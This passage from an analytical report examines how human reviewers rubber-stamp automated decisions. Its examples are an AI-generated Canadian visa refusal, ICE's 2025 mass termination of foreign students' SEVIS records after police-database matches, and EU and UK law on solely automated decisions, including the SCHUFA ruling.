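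A refusal in February 2026 showed how useful specific reasons can be. Kémy Adé, a health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing, was working at McMaster University and had applied for permanent residence. The refusal letter stated that her duties did not match the work experience she claimed, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026), citing the Toronto Star. But the letter listed duties that were not hers, including "wiring and assembling control circuits" and building robot panels, according to haroldbasset's Slashdot post, *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*. The Star attributed these duties to generative AI and believed this was the first time the department had explicitly mentioned using it in a refusal.

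The letter also included a disclaimer saying that an officer had verified all the generated content (haroldbasset (2026)). Anyone who compared the duties with Adé's application should have noticed that they described a different occupation. Either nobody compared them or the officer did so very carelessly. This is stronger evidence of rubber-stamping than anything in the Chinook cases, because the mistake was obvious and an officer had supposedly checked for it. It is still a single case, and it involved neither Chinook nor visitor visa triage.

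The department says officers may not use generative AI to support decisions on applications. Yet its February 2026 briefing for the minister also lists "generative AI for creating summaries" among the technologies it uses. The department may regard a summary as administrative work that comes before the decision, but in Adé's case the false description of her job was the reason for her refusal.

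## United States database and social media checks on student visas in 2025

Canadian visa officers delete their working spreadsheets, but lawsuits in the United States have uncovered timestamped emails from a much faster operation. In March and April 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which enforces immigration law inside the country, matched foreign students against a police database and ended thousands of their official records. For one batch of 735 students, an official ordered this 15 minutes after the State Department returned the list. The government also began screening students' social media, but far less is known about the software it uses for that.

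### From 1.3 million names to 6,400

A visa lets a student travel to the United States. Once there, the student needs lawful "status", which can continue after the visa expires. Schools and agencies track this status in the Student and Exchange Visitor Information System (SEVIS).

Most of the figures come from Andre Watson, then an assistant director at ICE's investigations arm, whom Judge Ana Reyes questioned on 29 April 2025. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment* (2025) records his answers but does not record him taking an oath. Watson said his staff called the effort the "Student Criminal Alien Initiative" and that nobody had put it in writing.

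| Step | Figure | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Students checked | Just under 1.3 million | Watson |
| First hits | Over 16,000, then 13,900 | Watson |
| Matches sent to the State Department | Just over 6,400 | Watson |
| Valid visas revoked | Over 3,000 | Watson, as a rough estimate |
| Student records ended | About 5,500 | A government witness in another case |
| ICE staff | 10 to 20, plus contractors | Watson, as a rough estimate |
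| Time taken | Two to three weeks at ICE, about three more at the State Department | Watson, as an estimate |

Michigan Public's *Minor infractions lead to big problems for international students* (2025) also gives the figure of 6,400, but it relies on Watson too, so it is not independent confirmation.

The figure of 5,500 appears in the same court's March 2026 decision in *Bushireddy v. Lyons* and covers January to early May 2025. The witness said that the office running SEVIS had ended only about six records on its own initiative in all of 2024. The witness counted only the records that office had ended, and both 6,400 and 5,500 are approximate, so the gap between them does not show that reviewers spared 900 students.

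### What a match meant

People can appear in the police database, the National Crime Information Center, without having been convicted of a crime. Watson agreed that it includes people whom police arrested but prosecutors never charged, people whose cases ended without a conviction, and even missing persons.

Akshar Patel, an information systems student in Texas, was in the database because of a reckless driving case from November 2018. The charge was dismissed the following February, and Patel had told government agencies about it at least twice. ICE ended his SEVIS record a few weeks before he was due to graduate.

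*Declaration of Andre Watson* (Watson, 2025), made under penalty of perjury, describes four students in Michigan. Two had been arrested for alleged assault, and the records did not show how either case had ended. A third had faced an assault charge that was dismissed. The fourth had no criminal match, only a record that border officers had once found the student inadmissible, but ICE ended the SEVIS records of all four.

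ICE staff were good at establishing identity. They cut 16,000 hits to 6,400, and a later quality check found only 23 false matches. If that check caught every error, 99.6 per cent of the matches identified the right person. But a correct match did not show that the student had met the legal test for losing status. Under the regulations, a student can lose status for a crime if convicted of a violent offence that carries a possible sentence of more than a year. Nobody has published the share of the 6,400 who met that test, and none of the students described here did.

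As with airline bookings, staff could weed out people with the same name without ever asking whether a dismissed driving charge mattered.

### Fifteen minutes for 735 students

The emails about Patel's batch allow a rough reconstruction:

1. At 4:58 p.m. on 1 April, Watson sent the State Department 735 names for review and "any action deemed appropriate".
2. At 3:35 p.m. the next day, a State Department employee replied that staff had run the data "against our systems". The reply put students with valid visas on one list and those without on another. It asked ICE to end the SEVIS records of the second group.
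3. At 3:50 p.m., an ICE division chief told staff to end the records of everyone on both lists.

Fifteen minutes for 735 students is about 1.2 seconds each. The State Department had the names for 22 hours and 37 minutes, but in its reply it described sorting people by whether they had a valid visa and did not mention their charges. The division chief departed from the State Department's request only by ending more records than it had asked for.

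ICE's earlier stage was slower. Assume that staff worked seven-hour days, five days a week, and spent all their time on the 16,000 hits:

- 10 staff for two weeks: 42,000 minutes ÷ 16,000 = 2.6 minutes per hit
- 20 staff for three weeks: 126,000 minutes ÷ 16,000 = 7.9 minutes per hit

That is enough time to read a short criminal record. Mansi Bushireddy, a computer science graduate, had a 2023 shoplifting charge that was listed as "DISMISSED" in ICE's spreadsheet. Officials still terminated her SEVIS record, a mistake that a simple filter for that word would have prevented.

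Watson told Judge Reyes that staff had done a "case-by-case review", sorting the matches by charge and outcome. When Reyes asked whether anyone had considered if Patel should be in the country, Watson replied that "each record was scrutinized based on the criminal history". KION reported that staff reviewed records individually only to confirm that both databases referred to the same person. This goes further than Watson's account, but the sorting had no visible effect on the outcome. Watson said that all the names came back from the State Department, and according to the American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy*, it remains unclear whether case-by-case review spared anyone.

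Staff may have barely looked at the charges, or they may have read them carefully under an instruction that any match was enough, in which case more time would not have changed the outcome. Either way, the software had found a name without recommending that the student's record be ended, and officials treated the match as if it settled the case. A count of the students whom ICE or the State Department spared despite a match, because the charge was minor, would show whether anyone had the authority to disagree.

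### The government's defence

The government argued that ending a SEVIS record does not end a student's status. Its lawyer, Johnny Walker, called the change "an investigative red flag" for a school or agency to follow up, and said that Patel had been lawfully present throughout. Watson argued in a declaration that Congress had directed ICE to monitor foreign students closely, especially after the September 2001 attacks, and that this included the power to end records when necessary. Watson added that the State Department is responsible for visa decisions.

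On this account, human judgement was supposed to come afterwards, but the people who had to exercise it, mainly school officials, had very little information. Bushireddy's university received a notice saying that she was "otherwise failing to maintain status" and that she had been identified in a criminal records check "and/or" had her visa revoked. The notice did not name the offence. The Department of Homeland Security's website said that students whose records ended for a status violation must apply for reinstatement or leave immediately.

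Walker conceded that this was not necessarily the right reason to select. He said he had no firsthand information, but his best guess was that staff chose it from a drop-down menu because it was the only option with a box for details of the match. If so, staff recorded a request for follow-up as an accusation because they were using a form designed for a different purpose. Judge Reyes pointed out that ICE could have written to the universities instead.

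Judges have mostly rejected the defence. New India Abroad's *U.S. court rebukes ICE for unlawful revocation of Indian student’s status* reports that Reyes ruled for Patel in February 2026, finding ICE's action arbitrary and capricious, meaning it lacked a reasoned basis. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan reached the same conclusion about Bushireddy three weeks later. In *Mashatti v. Lyons* (2026), decided in July, the judge rejected the argument about status with "Horsefeathers!" ICE had ended that student's record over a drink-driving arrest without knowing the outcome of the case.

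### Why ICE restored the records

On 25 April 2025 a government lawyer read out a statement from ICE in court. ICE promised to reactivate the records while it developed a policy on ending them, and not to change them again solely because of the police database match, according to Reader Supported News' *Trump Administration Reverses Abrupt Terminations of Foreign Students’ US Visa Registrations*. The lawsuits explain the reversal more convincingly than the official reason, which was the lack of a policy. "They got tired of losing," an immigration lawyer told Michigan Public. There were about 60 cases by then, and judges had ruled against the government in dozens of them.

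The new policy, released the next day, allows ICE to end a student's record when the State Department has revoked the student's visa with immediate effect, but only after confirming the revocation. It also lets the State Department consider unfavourable information from ICE when deciding whether to revoke a visa. A database match could therefore still lead ICE to end a student's record if the State Department revoked the visa because of it.

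SEVIS keeps a permanent history of the termination even after a record is restored, and the State Department did not restore the visas it had revoked. Students whose visas had been revoked could stay and study, but if they went home they would need a new visa to return.

In May 2025 Judge Jeffrey White issued a nationwide order barring the government from arresting students over the terminated records or reversing their reinstatement without good legal grounds. The government asked for a narrower order. In *Doe v. Trump* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), White kept it nationwide but made clear that ICE could still arrest a student based on new, independent information.

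The visa revocations are harder to challenge because the government maintains that courts cannot review them. Judge Patti Saris disagreed in March 2026 and let a lawsuit by a higher education group proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Student Visa Revocation Challenge Survives Dismissal* (2026). The State Department said it revoked 8,000 student visas in 2025, mostly after encounters with police. AIP reported that, as of March 2026, mass terminations had not resumed, but it was unclear whether new revocations still rested on simple database matches.

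### Screening social media

The claim that the government uses AI to flag students' posts has a weaker basis. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported State Department plans to use AI to revoke visas of students* summarises a March 2025 Axios story that relied on unnamed officials. They described a plan for AI to review visa holders' social media accounts for signs of sympathy with Hamas, the Palestinian group behind the October 2023 attack on Israel. Officials would also search SEVIS, news reports and lawsuits by Jewish students for visa holders arrested at protests.

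University teachers who sued over the policy described the programme, "Catch and Revoke", in similar terms, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *AAUP v. Rubio* (2025), but their description was an allegation. The public evidence does not show which program flags the posts, how many it flags or how often it is wrong. As in airline screening, even a small error rate could mean that most flags were false positives.

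In June 2025 the State Department announced that consular officers would check the online presence of everyone applying for a student or exchange visa, and told applicants to make their profiles public. It extended the checks to skilled workers on H-1B visas that December. Detailed instructions in a leaked cable told officers to look for hostility towards American citizens, culture, government or founding principles, and to save screenshots of what they found. If applicants had a history of political activism, officers had to consider whether they were likely to continue their activism in the United States.

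An officer following these instructions does some of the same work as a content moderator, but decides whether to admit a person rather than whether to remove a post. "Hostility" is much harder to verify than a name, since two careful officers could read the same joke about the president differently.

The cable warned that embassies might have to schedule fewer student interviews, which suggests that the checks take significant time, but the warning does not include a time per applicant. If a hypothetical officer spent four minutes on each application, six more minutes of searching would cut the number of decisions in a seven-hour day from 105 to 42. Officers at an embassy that did not reduce its appointments would have a strong reason to skim.

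### Analysts and a list of 5,000 names

The best evidence about people who reviewed students' political activity comes from the teachers' lawsuit, which went to trial in July 2025. That evidence concerns a list that people compiled, so it cannot show how well AI flags posts.

The government used a list of names from Canary Mission, an anonymous pro-Israel website that publishes profiles of people it accuses of hostility to Israel. It looked into more than 5,000 people named there, according to Good Morning America's *Judge finds Trump administration violated constitutional rights*. ICE's investigations arm moved about ten analysts, some of them from counterterrorism and cybersecurity, to a "tiger team". The team compiled more than 100 reports on protesters, and the agency referred dozens of cases to the State Department, according to Reader Supported News' *Judge Limits Government Actions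 Against Students, Scholars in Free Speech Case*.

That is roughly 500 names per analyst and, if there were not many more than 100 reports, about one report for every 50 names. The analysts did not report on everyone listed, but as with the airline data, the low rate may have little to do with their judgement, because many of the people listed could have been American citizens, whom ICE cannot deport. The website also determined whom the analysts looked at first, much as Facebook's software does for its reviewers.

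These analysts did much more than approve matches, because they also researched people and wrote reports. In September 2025, Judge William Young held that officials had violated the First Amendment by pursuing a policy of arresting and deporting noncitizens for pro-Palestinian protest in order to deter such speech, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the teachers. His main objection was to the purpose of the analysts' work, so more time per name would not have made the policy lawful.

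Young declared the policy unconstitutional in January 2026, and both sides appealed. That August, the American Association of University Professors and its fellow plaintiffs filed a brief defending the ruling (AAUP, 2026). They want the appeals court to block the policy permanently. The same month, a judge deciding a separate case brought by Stanford's student newspaper and an international student wrote that freedom of speech "is not the government's to take" (*Stanford Daily v. Rubio*, 2026).

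## When the law treats a human-signed decision as automated

Under European data protection law, a decision signed by a person can still count as automated if that person had no real part in it. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice went further and held that a credit score can itself count as the automated decision when lenders rely on it heavily. That reasoning would cover some visa ratings and moderation flags, depending on how closely reviewers follow them. Who is to blame for mistakes is a separate question, and the usual argument about it fits car drivers better than moderators or officials.

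### What "solely" means

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, it must provide safeguards, which normally include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the result. It must also give meaningful information about the logic involved.

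Suppose a bank's software rejects a loan application. If the bank sends the rejection straight out, the applicant can demand the protections of Article 22. If an employee first clicks "confirm", the bank can argue that a person decided and that Article 22 does not apply.

Wagner quotes 2017 guidance from the Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU data protection authorities that the European Data Protection Board later replaced. The guidance requires human oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the available input and output data.

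A reviewer may have authority or competence but not both. A moderator who cannot read the language of a post may still have the authority to keep it up, while the Polish job advisers whose managers prohibited changes lacked authority. The guidance sets no minimum review time, but nobody can consider all the available data in five seconds.

### How a credit score became a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. It compares each person with others who share certain characteristics and sends the resulting score to lenders. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, concerned a woman whom a lender had turned down after receiving negative information from SCHUFA.

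She asked SCHUFA to disclose her data and erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that the lenders made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection authority rejected her complaint, so she went to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU how to interpret Article 22.

The CJEU worked through three conditions:

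1. There must be a decision. The Court read the word broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
2. The decision must be based solely on automated processing. The score met this condition because software had produced it.
3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. According to the Wiesbaden court, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score played "a determining role".

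The human signature becomes irrelevant at the second step. A bank employee may have approved every refusal, but the Court was examining the score, which no employee had helped calculate.

The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If the score were treated as mere preparation and only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score. The bank would be unable to explain it either, because lenders generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates it.

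The ruling brought this kind of credit scoring under a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, so such scoring is legal only when an exception is available. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about the exception in German law, which regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

The CJEU did not say how heavily a lender has to rely on a score. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the CJEU accepted the Wiesbaden court's description of how the banks behaved, so it did not have to measure their reliance. Measuring it will be harder in other disputes, because a bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score might be following the score, or its staff might be finding the same problems in the applicants' accounts.

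### Applying the ruling to visa ratings and flags

Croydon's visa figures are from early 2017, before the GDPR applied, and the SCHUFA ruling does not bind British courts. The comparison can therefore test the ruling's reasoning, but it cannot show whether the Home Office broke the law.

| Condition | SCHUFA's score | Red visa rating in Croydon | Classifier's flag on a post |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decision about a person | Yes | Probably, since it assesses the applicant | Probably, since a post is its author's personal data |
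| Solely automated | Yes | Yes, once staff had typed in the details | Yes, though a user's report would not be |
| Significant effect because others rely on it | Yes, almost all low scores led to refusal | Doubtful, officers granted nearly half | Depends on the reviewer and the penalty |

The red rating does not meet the third condition, because officers refused only about half of red applications, far from "almost all". They followed green ratings much more closely, but people who get their visa have no reason to sue. Istanbul's "super green" cases, which left officers little to judge, are a better match. The closest match is the harm score for migrants wearing GPS tags. If Privacy International is right that caseworkers could not change the score, it alone determined how long a person had to wear the tag.

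Visa ratings also differ from credit scores because the Home Office both calculated the rating and made the decision, so it could have explained both to an applicant. The Court's concern about a gap in protection was explicitly about cases with three parties, and a government could argue that the ruling covers only those cases. The counter-argument is that the Court based its broad definition of "decision" on the wording and purpose of Article 22, which are the same however many organisations are involved. It would be surprising if an agency could avoid the rule by building its own software.

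When software removes a post without any review, the decision is solely automated, with or without the SCHUFA ruling. The question is harder when software flags a post and sends it to a person. In a case the Oversight Board decided in 2024, Meta's systems had flagged a video of a speech in Pakistan's parliament 45 times. One reviewer found a violation, another found none, and specialists then left the video up, so the flags clearly did not determine the outcome. A moderator who has six seconds per video and confirms nearly every label would be much closer to the German banks in the SCHUFA case.

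The decision must also affect the user significantly. Losing the account that brings in a shop's customers probably meets that test, but having one joke removed probably doesn't. Even where Article 22 applies, a platform could argue that its contract with users or EU law permits the automated decision. Users would then have a right to human intervention, which overlaps with the DSA's rule that software may not decide complaints alone.

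The GDPR does not cover the processing of personal data by police to prevent or investigate crime. A separate EU directive governs that processing and sets its own limits on automated decisions. Airline passenger screening has its own rules too, and in *Ligue des droits humains* the Court made the analysts' review a condition under them. A traveller whom police search after a match therefore could not rely directly on the SCHUFA ruling, however closely the officer followed the software.

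### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that these do not apply to earlier decisions. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Separate rules for police use the same definition, but their safeguards concern decisions with adverse effects.

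A token signature no longer stops a decision from counting as automated, because the Act requires human involvement to be meaningful. But the Act also loosens the rules on automated decisions, so an organisation may now automate most significant ones if it provides safeguards. The ICO, quoted by the legal blog Inside Privacy, calls the result "a right of challenge with safeguards". Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health.

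The ICO's draft guidance lists visa decisions among those with legal effects. The reviewer should understand the system's logic and limits, consider the relevant data, and have the discretion to change the result before it affects anyone. The reviewer must do this for every person. Designing the system or entering data does not count as human involvement, so the uploaders who type in visa applicants' incomes could not provide it.

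In one of the guidance's examples, an employer's clocking-in system flags a worker for repeated lateness. A manager reviews the data before issuing a warning, and the ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement. The example omits how long the manager spent and whether the manager has ever decided against a warning, which are the facts that would distinguish a review from a rubber stamp.

Under the guidance, organisations should also record how the person was involved. This would be difficult with IPIC, the Home Office's enforcement tool, because officials leave the least detailed record when they accept the recommendations most likely to harm a migrant.

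None of this guidance is final. The ICO began consulting on it in March 2026 and became the Information Commission that September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The regulator is also preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026).

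### The EU's unfinished reform

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The new wording would clarify that an organisation may automate a decision that meets the article's conditions even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026) objects that this moves the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

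National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, seem to have been unconvinced. A compromise text from early 2026 appeared to remove the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes its provisions on personal data, AI training and cookies, but does not mention automated decisions. This omission is consistent with EDRi's account of the earlier draft but does not confirm it.

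Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the European Parliament has more than 1,000 amendments to deal with. According to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Parliament should settle its position in February 2027, and only then can it negotiate with the Council. Until they agree, the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling continue to apply.

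### Who takes the blame

Data protection law classifies a decision as made by either a person or a machine. Wagner thinks this is a mistake, and that liability law makes it too. Under what he calls "binary liability", either the human or the machine must be at fault, although both contributed. An organisation can then blame the human, and nobody examines the software. Wagner wants the rules for full automation to cover quasi-automation too, and a person's liability to match the control they actually have.

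Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies automation and work, calls the person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In Elish's account, an operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it.

Drivers of partly self-driving cars fit this description well. Wagner cites research in which drivers needed about ten seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 280 metres in ten seconds. A driver who is legally responsible for the car over that distance has very little control over it.

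When a moderator wrongly removes a post, the user complains to the platform, and the DSA's duties fall on the company. In the Nairobi lawsuits, the moderators are suing Meta and its contractors, not defending their decisions against users. Visa and border officials also rarely answer personally in court for an honest mistake, because the law usually treats their decisions as the state's. The Canadian applicants who won their cases got a new decision from another officer, not damages from the first one.

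Police officers may be more exposed to personal liability. Wagner says they are personally liable for mistaken passenger searches, but the evidence, given in a footnote, is conversations with people who implemented or negotiated the passenger data rules. Liability also varies between countries, so the claim needs better evidence before it can be used to explain why police keep a person in the process.

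Reviewers do face blame at work. Moderators can lose bonuses or contracts over their accuracy scores, and British visa managers reviewed officers who departed from a rating. This pressure often discourages reviewers from overriding the machine, whereas a driver is blamed for failing to override it. Elish's idea therefore helps explain workplace discipline, but legal liability explains little about why platforms and visa offices employ reviewers.

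### Aviation's alternative

Wagner's preferred model is aviation's "just culture", defined in a 2014 EU regulation on incident reporting. Under this model, airlines and other aviation organisations should not punish front-line staff for actions or decisions that fit their training and experience, but should still act on gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts. Wagner adds that courts in aviation cases increasingly look at the organisation's responsibility, which encourages organisations to fix the system instead of finding a culprit.

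Under this model, a moderator could report a misleading label, or a removal they now think was wrong, without losing a bonus. Someone who clicked "confirm" all day without looking could still face discipline. British border officers had no dedicated way to report mistakes in Helios, so an agency that adopted the model would have to build one first.

Aviation accidents are rare, and investigators can spend months on one with the help of flight recorders. A large platform makes far too many moderation mistakes to investigate each, so it would have to look for patterns in samples. A contractor that must show its client 95 per cent accuracy also has little reason to invite reports of errors. Even if the reviewer is protected, a person who was refused a visa still needs the organisation to correct the decision.

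### Better review or better paperwork

Wagner hoped that stricter rules would lead employers to give reviewers more time, training and authority, so that their systems no longer counted as quasi-automated. But employers could meet a duty to record human involvement more cheaply, with a compulsory tick box or a stock sentence, like the copied notes in Croydon or the assurance in Kémy Adé's refusal letter that an officer had verified its contents.

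Paperwork can even make review worse. A Croydon officer had 5.6 minutes for a green application, so spending one minute recording the review would leave 18 per cent less time for doing it.

Numerical tests can also be manipulated. If regulators treated a 5 per cent override rate as proof of agency, a manager could tell staff to reject one flag in 20. Staff who chose those flags at random would satisfy the regulator without improving their decisions.

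The existing rules have not prevented weak review. The ICO's draft impact assessment, ICO (2026), found that organisations implemented meaningful human involvement inconsistently. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the regulator also talked to more than 30 employers about recruitment software and found that they often relied on it without effective human oversight. These failures support a stricter test, but they also suggest that adding another formal duty will not be enough.

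The objection is strongest against records that a reviewer can complete without reviewing anything. It is much weaker against planted errors and blind second decisions, because a reviewer cannot pass these checks by filling in a template. But these checks cost more, and some organisations would rather automate openly, which British law now makes easier.

Treating a human-signed decision as automated might help the person affected. People can ask for a human to reconsider an openly automated refusal, but they may have no such right when someone has hurriedly signed it. The reviewer must have the time and authority to reach a different answer, or the review will be another formality.
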